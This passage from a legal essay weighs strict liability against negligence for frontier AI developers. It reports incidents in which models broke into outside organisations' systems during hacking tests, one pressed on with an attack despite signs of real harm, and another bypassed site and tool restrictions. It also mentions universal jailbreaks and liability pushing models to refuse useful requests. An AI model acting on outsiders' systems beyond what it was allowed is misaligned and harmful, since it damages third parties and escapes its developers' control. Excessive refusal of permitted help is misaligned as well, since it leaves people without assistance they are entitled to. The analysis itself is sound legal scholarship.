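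The British Columbia Law Institute, a Canadian law-reform body, recommends a narrower version, with a presumption in the victim's favour in some cases where nobody can explain the AI system's behaviour well enough to make proving fault practical. California's instruction on design defects goes further in one respect, since the manufacturer must justify its design even when someone can explain how the product works.

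Reversing the burden matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. In the earlier dispute, two experts disagreed about whether a $5 million monitoring system was worth installing. If the jury cannot tell which expert is right, the power company loses under the ordinary rule but wins this point under the reversed one. The company might still have to prove that the system would have stopped the attack.

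The rule would not achieve Weil's main goal, which is to make developers pay for residual risk. But it could come close where experts cannot agree on which precautions are adequate, because even a conscientious developer may then be unable to prove that it took them.

### The case for less liability

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, fears that tort suits could end the rapid innovation that software companies have enjoyed. He points out that limits on liability also protected the makers of COVID vaccines, rocket companies and social media platforms. Yet he doubts that software's traditional protection from liability can last for AI, and he is not sure that it should. He thinks developers who simply defend the status quo are taking a large risk, because judges could impose strict liability without legislation.

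Ball considers two compromises. Developers could accept a central regulator in exchange for protection from suits, or they could earn that protection by following best practices set by the industry or a standards body. Under the second option, a developer could still ignore the standard and rely on its insurance. Even more than Choi's professional standard, this option would give up the safeguard of *The T.J. Hooper*, which lets courts find an industry's customary practices negligent.

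His more original idea is to replace most tort claims with contracts that AI systems negotiate on behalf of the developer and its business customers. A developer might promise generous compensation to a florist, whose uses carry little risk, and much less to a hospital. In return for taking part, developers would be protected from tort suits.

This contractual approach is an attractive way for two businesses to share a foreseeable risk, but the people harmed by frontier AI will often not be parties to the contract. Ball suggests that contracts could include compensation for outsiders and that lawmakers could set minimum terms. Without such terms, neither business would have much reason to compensate outsiders generously. Ball also says the scheme is unsuitable for catastrophes, for which he suggests narrow technical standards or collective insurance like the nuclear industry's.

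Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025. As Weil summarises his argument, Frazier thought it premature to rely on existing tort law while society was still forming its norms about AI. He also doubted that judges had the necessary technical expertise, and worried that differing state rules would disadvantage smaller developers. Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as Frazier believes, companies will still have strong incentives to build it even if they must pay for the harm it does. Frazier's concern for small companies also applies less to frontier AI, because only a handful of very large developers train the most capable models.

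## Does frontier AI development meet the legal test?

No US court is known to have applied the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities to AI or other software, and no plaintiff is known to have pleaded it against an AI developer. Porcaro wrote in July 2026 that it was "a matter of time" before someone tried. Plaintiffs have so far relied on more familiar claims. In *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a wrongful-death suit filed in San Francisco, the plaintiff alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict products liability and negligence.

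The facts alleged in *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026) come closer to meeting the test. Florida alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, released their technology knowing it might cause harm as great as human extinction. But the state uses this allegation to argue that ChatGPT is a defective product. Products liability already gives such plaintiffs a strict liability claim, which may explain why they have not tried the harder argument that developing frontier AI is an abnormally dangerous activity.

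Any answer about frontier AI is therefore a prediction. It depends partly on which Restatement the state's courts follow and which activity the plaintiff names. Training a model, testing its hacking skills, running it inside the company and selling access to it carry different risks, so a judge could classify one as abnormally dangerous but not the others.

### The size of the risk

Factors (a) and (b) concern how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The Second Restatement's commentary says a fairly small likelihood can be enough if the possible harm is very great, as with a nuclear explosion. A plaintiff could therefore argue that a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill a million people is a grave risk, since it amounts to a thousand expected deaths, though the probability itself would be hard to prove.

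There is good evidence that models are becoming more capable of causing harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of official testing, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. In May 2026 the Institute added that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the pace had quickened. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's announcement that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Porcaro notes that Anthropic also disclosed, in November 2025, that state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude to try to break into American government systems.

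None of this gives a probability of catastrophe, and developers' own estimates can sound reassuring. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer and judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Either side in a lawsuit could quote this judgment in its favor. The estimate excludes deliberate misuse and predates the models that broke into outside companies' computers in 2026.

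The Effective Altruism Forum post *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should* argues that the risk of a global catastrophe caused by AI should not qualify for strict liability. When courts imposed strict liability for blasting or for keeping wild animals, those activities had already hurt people, and everyone agreed they were dangerous. The English judges who developed the doctrine had seen such accidents. AI has not yet caused a global catastrophe, and experts disagree about whether it will.

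This describes the precedents well, but neither Restatement requires a past disaster or a consensus. The Third requires a "foreseeable" risk, and people can foresee things that have never happened. The practical difficulty is evidence. In *Indiana Harbor*, Posner judged the danger of a careful shipment from the facts in the record and found it negligible. A judge who hears one respected scientist predict disaster and another dismiss the idea may well leave the ordinary negligence rule in place.

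Plaintiffs have an easier case with smaller harms. Since the forum post appeared, models have broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, so that danger is no longer theoretical. But the damage so far has been slight, and a judge might doubt that the harm is serious enough for the doctrine to apply.

A plaintiff might try to combine the two by using the risk of catastrophe to get the activity classified as abnormally dangerous, then claiming for a smaller intrusion. Section 519 makes this difficult because it limits strict liability to the kinds of harm that make the activity abnormally dangerous. If a judge classified frontier training that way because a model might help someone start a pandemic, a company with wrecked servers would be in roughly the position of the motorist who ran into the sleeping bear. It would need to persuade the judge that destructive hacking was one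 of the dangers that justified the classification.

### What remains after reasonable care

Factor (c), whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, will probably decide most cases. Weil considers this the key issue under the Third Restatement. He thinks a highly significant risk of catastrophe would remain even if developers took reasonable care, but he expects others to dispute this.

When courts ask whether reasonable care can remove an activity's danger, they take the activity as given. If a contractor could exercise reasonable care by not blasting at all, no activity would ever qualify for strict liability, because the danger of any activity can be avoided by not doing it. The relevant risk from a released model is therefore the risk that remains after testing, safeguards and monitoring. A developer cannot defeat a strict liability claim by arguing that it could have withheld the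 model.

The best evidence about misuse comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In every system it tested, it found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that overrides a model's safeguards against many kinds of harmful request. The institute works with developers to strengthen their safeguards, so its finding also covers companies that were working on the problem.

Care still makes a considerable difference. The institute also found that experts needed more and more time to discover jailbreaks for some models and some types of request. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government summary, notes that protection varies between companies. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost differed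 more than a hundredfold between the weakest and the strongest, and two of the models withstood every attack (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). If one developer's safeguards cost a hundred times more to defeat than another's, much of the danger from the weaker model may come from a lack of care.

A jailbreak also leads to injury only if an attacker finds it, obtains help that he could not easily have got elsewhere, and carries out the attack. The institute's finding proves that some danger remains despite due care, but a court following Posner would want to know how large that danger is.

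Internal use has already produced real intrusions. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The models were supposed to be solving a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a standard hacking game, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

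That seems very similar to the leaking tank car. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misconfigured test environment, and adds that the models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards. If a correct configuration would have kept the models inside the test environment, reasonable care would have prevented the intrusions, and negligence is the right rule under Posner's reasoning.

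The plaintiff could reply that expert testers keep having these accidents. The UK AI Security Institute reported one of its own a few days after Anthropic did. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers were unsure when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. If even an official safety body can be surprised, perhaps surprises are part of testing such models and not a sign of carelessness. But the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and had not told it to stay offline. A court could easily decide that a more careful tester would have withheld access and told the model to stay offline.

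Testers cannot count on the model to stop itself. Anthropic altered the record of one incident so that it contained stronger signs that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack anyway, although it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) helps plaintiffs more because it also covers the company's ordinary internal use. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact and considered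 these cases much less severe than the earlier intrusions. Even so, the model had acted on outsiders' systems in ways its developer did not intend, and no criminal was to blame.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A developer could cite this as proof that a simple precaution removes the danger. A plaintiff could call the same step a change in the activity, like moving blasting out of a city, and Posner thought the purpose of strict liability was to encourage such changes. The plaintiff's argument seems stronger when a model's task requires web access. A developer can test a model's hacking skills on isolated machines, but it cannot isolate an AI research assistant that must search online.

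Both sides also face the problem Choi identified, that experts have not settled what careful AI development requires. Until they do, nobody can measure the risk that remains even when developers are careful.

### Whether the activity is common

More than a billion people use AI, but only a few companies train frontier models. Weil says training and deploying frontier models are "clearly not" activities of common usage, at least for now, because they require enormous computing resources. This follows Judge Moran's approach in *Indiana Harbor* of counting the people who carry on the activity.

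A developer would compare itself to an electricity company, whose wires count as common usage under the Third Restatement's commentary. A popular chatbot also reaches most homes and offices. The developer could add that the people exposed to its risks are largely those who benefit, which is similar to the Restatement's reason for exempting drivers.

The comparison works for selling access to a chatbot, but it is much less convincing for a test in which a developer switches off a model's safeguards and tells it to hack. Very few organisations run such tests, and the public does not take part in them. Training falls between the two because the public uses the resulting models but does not take part in training them. A plaintiff should therefore describe the activity as narrowly as the facts allow, and a developer should describe it as broadly as it can.

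The answer may also change over time. Ramakrishnan expects more developers, including foreign ones, to learn to build models with highly dangerous capabilities, and concludes that it will become harder to call the development of such models uncommon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that openly available Chinese models would match his company's newest hacking capabilities within a year and a half.

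That conclusion depends on which activity becomes common. If the number of frontier developers rose from five to thirty, training frontier models would still be rare by Moran's standard. But if millions of people ran open-weight models with the same abilities on their own computers, using them would be common, and a court might see releasing another one as common too. Under the Second Restatement, a judge could weigh common usage against the other factors, while under the Third it would rule out strict liability even if the activity had become more dangerous.

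### Location and value to the community

Factor (e), an unsuitable location, made sense for reservoirs and explosives, which endanger whatever is nearby. A model that can reach any computer on the internet can cause harm far from where it runs. A plaintiff could argue that the relevant place is the network, so that testing a hacking model on a machine with an internet connection is like blasting in a built-up area. The analogy is reasonable but adds little, because the developer can usually fix the problem by disconnecting the machine, which returns the dispute to factor (c), whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk. In a state that still follows Maryland's view that the doctrine concerns dangers connected with land, the court might reject the claim without considering any of the factors.

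Factor (f), value to the community, favours developers more clearly. Ramakrishnan thinks that releasing advanced models to diagnose illness is probably good for society on balance, even if developing fully autonomous general-purpose agents is not. Judges who use advanced models at work may readily accept that they are valuable. Testing models' capabilities, the activity most likely to cause an escape, is also valuable because developers do it to protect the public from those capabilities.

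Courts have held blasters strictly liable even when their work was valuable to the community, as with the tunnel in *Spano*. An activity's value to the community matters most when the other factors are evenly balanced, and only in states that still use the Second Restatement's test.

### Suppliers and malicious users

A plaintiff in the earlier misuse example, where a criminal uses a released model to attack a power company, faces two further obstacles. One is that courts are reluctant to impose this kind of liability on suppliers of dangerous things. Ramakrishnan cites *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), in which the Oregon Supreme Court required the danger to be "inherent in the activity itself" and not the result of improper use. The same position appears in the Third Restatement's commentary on gun sales.

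A gun shop has no control over a gun once the customer leaves, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers processes every request the attacker sends, can watch for suspicious ones and can cut him off. Monsanto was protected in the *Bloomington* case because its customer controlled the waste, and that argument is much weaker for the developer of a hosted model. The power company could argue that the developer was still carrying on the dangerous activity when the attack took place.

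An open-weight developer is much closer to the gun maker, because it gives up control when it publishes the weights. If courts relied on control, they might hold the hosted developer strictly liable but not the open-weight developer, even though publishing the weights made misuse harder to prevent. That would oddly encourage developers to publish their weights. A legislature could avoid this, as the Future of Life Institute's bill does by keeping open-weight developers liable after publication.

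The other obstacle, the Third Restatement's "all actors" condition, is more serious. It assumes that everyone, including the attacker, takes reasonable care, so the risk of deliberate misuse seems not to count, however easily a model's safeguards fail.

The power company has more room to argue for strict liability under the Second Restatement, because factor (c) does not mention "all actors." The company could cite *Yukon Equipment*, but the explosives stored in that case could have gone off without the thieves, whereas a model on a server does not attack a power company until somebody asks it to or it misbehaves on its own.

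The Future of Life Institute, promoting its bill, describes catastrophes such as an AI-assisted bioweapon as "exactly the kind of risk the law has always treated as abnormally dangerous". For misuse, this considerably overstates the precedents. Under them, a strict liability claim would probably fail in most states, which is a reason to pass a statute.

### Why the escape example fits better

In the earlier example of a model escaping a test environment, the developer has not supplied the model to anyone. It is running its own model for its own purposes, as a contractor sets off its own dynamite, so the gun cases are not relevant. No criminal intervenes either, and the "all actors" condition excludes only the danger that careful testers, contractors and computer owners would have prevented. The facts also resemble the escape of water in *Rylands*.

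The common usage factor is also easier to satisfy, since few organisations test frontier models for their ability to hack. The main dispute is therefore over residual risk. The incidents of 2026 do not settle it, because most involved an internet connection that a more careful tester could have removed. The outsider would have a stronger case with evidence that a model had escaped containment as good as any in the industry through a flaw nobody knew about. One such escape would not prove that the risk was highly significant, but several at different companies might.

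If the model got in through a flaw that the outsider should have repaired months earlier, the developer could also argue that the intrusion would not have happened if everyone had been careful. If the model only copied files, the outsider would have trouble showing the physical injury or property damage that the doctrine traditionally requires.

A third kind of case falls between these two. Suppose a customer gives a released AI agent an innocent task, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers and disables them because that seems the quickest way to finish. The developer has supplied the model to someone else, which counts against strict liability. But the customer was careful and nobody intended harm, so the "all actors" condition does not rule out strict liability if the developer and the hospital were careful too. If the developer hosts the model, the hospital has a better claim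 than the power company.

### Limiting the rule to dangerous capabilities

Strict liability could be limited to harm from "abnormally dangerous capabilities", meaning those that make a model's release abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan considers and rejects this idea, but agrees that some capabilities are easy to classify. Designing new germs without human help would count, but sending emails efficiently would not, even though it helps people who spread malicious software.

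He tests the idea on abilities that are harder to separate. One model can find flaws in simple code, a stronger one can find flaws in sophisticated code, and a third can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself, which might kill thousands of people or destroy billions of dollars' worth of property. If only the third ability is abnormally dangerous, a court must explain why the second is not, since finding a flaw in sophisticated code may be the hardest part of the attack. If the second also qualifies, strict liability covers a skill that security teams use every day to repair their own software.

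Ramakrishnan sees no natural boundary between these abilities. In his view, the important differences are how likely each is to cause serious harm and how strong a reason the developer had for releasing it, both of which juries already consider in negligence cases. He adds that both factors will change as powerful models spread. Once attackers can easily get such a model elsewhere, publishing another may help defenders more than it helps attackers.

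Strict liability does not require a natural boundary, because the law often has to divide a continuous scale. Posner worried about how many other chemicals would qualify for strict liability if acrylonitrile did, but courts have imposed it for dynamite without extending it to every flammable liquid. A legislature could also use a technical scale to set the boundary. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, sorts its hacking tasks into four levels of difficulty by the skill and experience a human would need to complete them, and a statute could apply strict liability to models that reliably complete tasks at the highest level.

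But a fixed threshold would soon become outdated. If the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every few months, a threshold that covers one or two models this year could cover every leading model next year and many free ones soon after. The legislature would have to keep raising it or accept strict liability for a large part of the industry.

The threshold would also leave a difficult question about causation. Suppose a model can attack a power grid by itself, but a criminal uses it only to find a flaw in the grid's software, then plans and carries out the attack without it. A weaker model, below the threshold, could have found the same flaw. The developer would be liable if liability depends on what the model can do, but not if it depends on the capability that caused the harm. The second rule would also require the court to determine how much the model contributed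 to the attack.

Courts could avoid much of this difficulty by classifying a developer's activities instead of its model's capabilities. Testing a model's ability to attack real systems, while its safeguards are off and it has some route to the outside world, is a fairly well-defined activity, and few organisations do it. A judge could treat it as abnormally dangerous without deciding anything about coding assistants or chatbots. The plaintiff would still have to prove that even careful testing leaves a highly significant risk, and the ruling would not help victims of misuse.

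## Should developers pay for all the harm they cause or only for unjustified harm?

A legislature could adopt strict liability even if frontier AI fails the common-law test, so it matters how negligence and strict liability would each change what developers do. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School gave the standard economic analysis in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). He judged the rules by the benefits people get from their activities, minus the cost of precautions and the harm from accidents, and left out legal costs and fairness. He restated the analysis in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018).

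### Care and activity

Shavell distinguishes the level of care, or how carefully people do something, from the level of activity, or how much of it they do. A driver's speed is part of care, and the number of miles driven is activity. For a frontier developer, care includes testing and safeguards, while activity includes how many models it trains and how widely it sells them. Negligence and strict liability can both lead a developer to take proper care, but only strict liability makes it count the risk that remains despite that care when it decides how much to do.

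Suppose a developer could sell an AI agent to as many as four industries. In each industry, reasonable care costs $3 million and leaves $5 million of expected harm to strangers, for example a 1% chance of a $500 million accident. Without that care, the expected harm would be $12 million. A strictly liable developer takes care because its total expected cost is $8 million with care and $12 million without it. Under negligence the developer also takes care, because spending the $3 million frees it from paying for any accidents.

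The rules give different answers about how many industries to enter. Before the cost of care and accidents, the four would earn the developer $20 million, $12 million, $7 million and $6 million. Entering any of them costs society $8 million, counting both care and harm. A strictly liable developer pays the whole $8 million, but under negligence it pays only the $3 million for care. In millions of dollars:

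| Industry | Earnings | Developer's profit under negligence | Developer's profit under strict liability | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 17 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 12 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 6 | 3 | −2 | −2 |

Under strict liability, the developer therefore enters only A and B, which is best for society and produces a net gain of $16 million. Under negligence it enters all four, and the net gain falls to $13 million because C and D cost society more than they are worth. If several developers compete, negligence also leads customers to buy too many agents, because the price of an agent leaves out the residual harm to strangers.

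The result is different when the victims are the customers. If they know how dangerous the product is, they take the danger into account and buy the right amount under either rule. If they underestimate the danger, they buy too much under negligence. The economic case for strict liability is therefore strongest for harm to strangers, who don't get to decide whether the product is worth the risk.

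Strict liability can also make firms more careful. Shavell points out that negligence encourages only the precautions a court can check. A construction firm may keep using an old crane because nobody could easily prove that it needed a new one, but a strictly liable firm would replace the crane if that cost less than the accidents it prevented. The 1980 article similarly argues that negligence will not make a company do enough safety research if courts do not ask how much it should do. This supports Weil's argument that only strict liability rewards developers for trying to invent new safeguards.

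Victims can prevent accidents too, and negligence gives them more reason to do so. A company that expects to bear its own losses has a strong reason to protect its computers. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the two sides' care and the victim's losses can give both sides the right incentives, because each would have to bear the whole loss. He prefers strict liability when controlling the injurer's activity matters more than controlling the victim's. He thinks it does in most accidents, because people already have strong reasons to avoid being hurt, but he accepts that this is less true when only property is at risk.

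Hacking often threatens only property or data, so victims' incentives to take care deserve more weight in AI cases than in blasting cases. A defence based on the victim's carelessness would preserve some of these incentives. A court can easily check whether a company installed a security update, but it would struggle to decide whether the company should have connected a particular machine to the internet.

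### When other people benefit

Some activities also have external benefits, meaning they help people who do not pay for them. In the example, the agent might find flaws in free software that millions of people use. Suppose it produces $4 million in external benefits in each industry. The net cost to society of entering an industry is then $4 million ($8 million for care and harm minus the $4 million benefit), so all four industries are worth entering.

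Negligence now produces the right result. A strictly liable developer still enters only A and B, because it pays for the harm but receives nothing for the external benefit. Society therefore misses out on the $5 million gain from C and D. With these numbers, negligence does better than strict liability whenever the external benefit exceeds $1.5 million per industry.

But negligence leads to the right decision here partly by luck. If a fifth industry would earn the developer $3.5 million, the developer would enter it because care costs only $3 million, even though society would lose $500,000. Shavell explains that negligence gives exactly the right incentive only if the external benefit happens to equal the residual harm.

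Shavell proposes combining strict liability with a subsidy. If the government pays the developer $4 million for each industry it enters, the developer's cost falls from $8 million to $4 million. The developer then enters all four original industries and stays out of the fifth. Shavell concedes that neither rule is ideal without a subsidy, and that which one is better depends on the size of the harm and the external benefit.

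Weil, who also favours subsidies, describes letting developers avoid paying for harm as a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy". He adds that developers may be able to make their models much safer without losing many of the benefits. If so, strict liability would mostly lead them to make their models safer rather than abandon useful projects.

In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also argues that a frontier system worth more to society than it costs should be profitable to build even if its developer pays for the harm. This holds only if developers can charge for most of the value they create or the government makes up the difference. Industries C and D, for example, are worth more than they cost when the external benefit is counted, but a strictly liable developer would lose money on them without a subsidy.

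A court cannot create a subsidy, and Ramakrishnan thinks Congress is unlikely to create a suitable one soon. He argues that until it does, judges have good reason not to impose strict liability on activities with large external benefits. He thinks general-purpose models are especially likely to have such benefits, as computers and the internet did.

### Why a subsidy might not help

Ramakrishnan also argues that a general subsidy would not solve the problem even if Congress passed one. Liability affects how a model answers particular questions as well as whether a developer releases it. For example, a developer must decide how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. It can influence this by training the model on examples of good answers and writing principles for it to follow.

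Suppose a million people ask about the medicine, and the model's answers prevent ten accidental overdoses but help one person harm himself. A developer that is strictly liable for self-harm pays for the one injury and receives nothing for preventing the ten overdoses. It can avoid paying by making the model refuse to answer. A subsidy for releasing the model would not change this incentive, because the developer would receive the money whether or not the model answered. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified.

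A subsidy could work if it specifically rewarded useful answers to dosage questions. But the government would need a similar subsidy for every other kind of useful but risky answer, and would have to decide which answers were useful. Ramakrishnan doubts that legislators will enact such a scheme, and is not sure they should, because running it would take a great deal of expertise.

Medical diagnosis raises the same problem. If a chatbot gives a doctor information that is plainly made up, Ramakrishnan thinks it may be right to hold the developer liable without proof of fault. But the chatbot might instead suggest a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, and the patient might die. If the developer had to pay for every such death, it might not offer the tool, even if doctors who used it made fewer mistakes overall.

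In his earlier example of the coding tutor, a beginner learns programming from a model and then steals cryptocurrency. The developer usually cannot tell a future thief from any other beginner, so its surest way to avoid liability would be to teach everyone less. Similarly, the model might refuse a request for code that someone could misuse, even though the person asking is probably honest.

Competition should limit these refusals even under strict liability, since developers whose models refuse too often will lose customers. But this incentive is weak when a subscriber pays the same fee whether or not an answer saves a life, and weaker still when the user pays nothing.

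Two of these examples are also weaker objections to Weil's own proposal. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host describes him as less concerned with how companies serve their customers, for instance with AI doctors, than with harm to third parties. A strict liability rule limited to third parties need not cover the person who asks about a dose or the patient whose doctor uses a chatbot. The coding tutor example remains a problem because the theft victim is a third party.

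A court applying strict liability could still reject the theft victim's claim by holding that the thief's choice broke the chain of causation. But if courts did this for every crime, strict liability would not cover an AI-assisted bioweapon attack either, which is one of the main dangers its supporters want it to cover. Supporters need a way to distinguish the tutor case from the bioweapon case, and the ordinary rules of causation do not clearly provide one.

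Vaccines provide the best evidence that liability can keep useful products off the market. Ramakrishnan cites research by Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor, who found that vaccine research flourished and several new vaccines won approval after Congress shielded manufacturers from liability. This supports his general point, but vaccines are an unusually favourable example because they protect many people who never take them. Congress also set up a programme to compensate people injured by vaccines.

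### Which kinds of misuse developers should pay for

Some people in the industry think the developer of a general-purpose model should never be liable for its misuse. Ramakrishnan cites Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, who argued in 2024 that liability should apply to specific applications of a technology and not to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption for misuse indefensible. Under such an exemption, a developer that ignored an obvious and cheap safeguard against a serious crime would owe the victims nothing.

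Shavell's analysis suggests that the choice of rule could depend on the kind of misuse, with strict liability becoming more attractive as the expected harm grows and negligence as the external benefit grows. A model's ability to design new pathogens could cause enormous harm and is useful to relatively few people. Its ability to teach programming or send emails efficiently helps many people, few of whom will use it to commit crimes. Considering only the effect on activity levels, this favours strict liability for harm from pathogen design and negligence for crimes committed with the help of programming lessons or emails.

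Ramakrishnan would keep the negligence standard even for harm involving germs, partly because he worries that developers could go bankrupt and partly because dangerous capabilities may spread anyway.

Another problem is that a developer may have to pay for someone else's carelessness. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that gets a model's weights from a developer and retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases, but does it badly, and the model misdiagnoses a patient. He thinks the university should perhaps pay, but the developer should not unless it had reason to distrust the university. A developer that had to pay anyway might stop sharing its models with hospitals and researchers.

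He adds that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that a developer would find it hard to foresee the risks or insure against them. The California Supreme Court relied on a similar concern in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), when it refused to hold manufacturers liable for dangers in other companies' products. It doubted that manufacturers could insure against every hazard in every product someone might use with theirs.

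Weil draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a lack of insurance. He wants the law to require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. If a developer could neither find affordable insurance nor persuade investors to put up enough money to cover the risk, it would not be allowed to deploy the model. An insurer's refusal could be a useful warning about a model that might help someone attack a power grid, but for a model shared with a university, it might show only that insurers have little experience with AI.

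Negligence also leaves developers with some responsibility for harm that users do to themselves. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that tells a suicidal user how to kill himself, although readily available monitoring would have detected strong signs of distress. He would let courts set a high bar for such claims, but he would not exclude them.

### When negligence makes developers too cautious

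Supporters of strict liability can reply that negligence also makes developers overcautious, because courts make mistakes. In the earlier example, $5 million of expected harm remains after a developer takes reasonable care. Suppose another safeguard would reduce the expected harm to $4 million but cost $2 million, partly because it blocks useful requests. A strictly liable developer would leave it out, because it would cost more than the harm it prevents.

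Under negligence, the developer might install the safeguard anyway. Suppose the chance that a jury would wrongly find the developer careless is 50% with the existing precautions and 10% with the safeguard added. The safeguard then cuts the developer's expected payments from $2.5 million to $0.4 million, saving $2.1 million for a cost of $2 million. Shavell notes that uncertainty about court decisions can plausibly have this effect. Weil adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they need not decide what reasonable care requires in such a technical field.

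Ramakrishnan admits that mistaken verdicts, legal costs and pressure to settle can make developers too cautious under negligence. He answers that judges can dismiss weak claims early. They can rule that no reasonable jury could find the developer's conduct careless, or that a developer owes no duty in a certain kind of case, as they did for car dealers whose customers have no driving licence.

This answer is only partly convincing for a new technology, because developers will not know which claims judges will dismiss until they have seen some dismissed. If judges dismiss too many, careless developers will escape liability. Clearer precedents would gradually reduce this kind of overcaution, but they would not remove the incentive that strict liability gives developers to refuse useful requests, because that incentive exists even if courts never make a mistake.

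### Whether releasing a model can itself be negligent

Shavell's objection to negligence depends on courts finding companies negligent only for taking too little care, not for doing too much of an activity. If a court could hold the developer negligent just for entering industries C and D, the developer would stay out of them under either rule. Shavell acknowledges this, but also reports the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky's point that too many companies might enter the market even if courts judged each company's activity correctly.

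Shavell thinks courts usually ignore activity levels because they lack the necessary information. A judge can decide whether someone drove too fast, but would struggle to decide how many miles that person should drive each year. In the example, the judge would need to know what the developer earns in each industry and how much harm to expect there. Shavell adds that courts are more likely to consider an activity level when the right level is obvious.

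The dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan over whether releasing a model can be negligent depends on this point. In his July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil relies on failures that come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", for which a court cannot name a precaution the developer failed to take.

Weil acknowledged in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution that no formal rule stops courts from asking whether an activity was worth its risks, but said that in practice they do not ask. Ramakrishnan accepts this about driving but not about releasing a dangerous model. He finds it more natural to describe such a release as a lack of care in developing and releasing models than as too much activity. He thinks a developer that defended a release by saying it had no way to reduce the danger would be inviting punitive damages.

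His best American authority is *Lance v. Wyeth*. A woman took the prescription diet drug Redux for several months in 1997 and died in 2004, soon after doctors diagnosed a serious lung disease. The suit alleged that Wyeth, which marketed the drug, was negligent in selling it at all and should have withdrawn it before she took it. Wyeth argued that a drug company could be liable only for manufacturing defects or inadequate warnings. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected this argument 4–2 in January 2014, as How Appealing reported, and let the claim proceed.

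The decision answers part of Weil's argument. Mondaq's *Lance v. Wyeth* reports that the court found no precedent making a safer alternative design an absolute requirement for every design claim. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the company should not have sold the drug, without identifying a change that would have made it safe. Drug and Device Law Blog, which is critical of the decision, notes that the court described a continuum of duties that includes taking a product off the market. The following month, the same court, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, told a lower court to reconsider *Owens v. Wyeth* (2014) in light of *Lance*.

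But the duty in *Lance* applies to a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take. A frontier model that helps millions of people and a few criminals does not fit that description. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2014) considered the decision narrower than some of its language suggests. The court also held only that Wyeth could be liable if the plaintiff proved the allegations.

The English case Ramakrishnan cites, *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), supports a broader principle but is a weaker precedent. A batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground, and it struck Bessie Stone on the road outside. Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket where it creates a substantial risk, which supports the idea that an activity can be negligent even if no precaution would make it safe. But Stone lost because balls had left the ground only about six times in some thirty years, and the House of Lords considered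 the risk too small to make the club negligent. American courts also need not follow English decisions.

*Lance* is more relevant to releasing a model, while *Bolton* is more relevant to training or testing one, because the club was using its own ground when the ball escaped. Either way, the plaintiff would have to show that the developer knew or should have known about a serious danger. That would be difficult if the model behaved in a way no expert expected, but easier if earlier tests had shown similar behaviour.

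There is no good count of how often courts have found it negligent to carry on an activity at all. Shavell quotes the Third Restatement, which says negligence claims against a person's entire activity "are uncommon". Ramakrishnan replies that courts regularly consider the narrower question of whether the remaining danger makes a product unreasonable to manufacture or release. Both statements can be true, because a court can find it unreasonable to sell a particular drug without deciding how many drugs a company should sell.

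Ramakrishnan is probably right that negligence can cover an extreme case, such as releasing a model that its developer expects to attack other people's computers. Weil's prediction seems more likely to hold when a very useful model has a small chance of causing a disaster and the developer could have waited six months for better safety tools. A court would have to compare the value of releasing the model sooner with a danger that experts cannot measure, and *Lance* gives little guidance on how.

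Even if courts made this comparison perfectly, a negligence rule would leave strangers or their insurers to bear the $10 million of expected harm from industries A and B, which are worth entering.

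## Proving fault and cause when the developer holds the evidence

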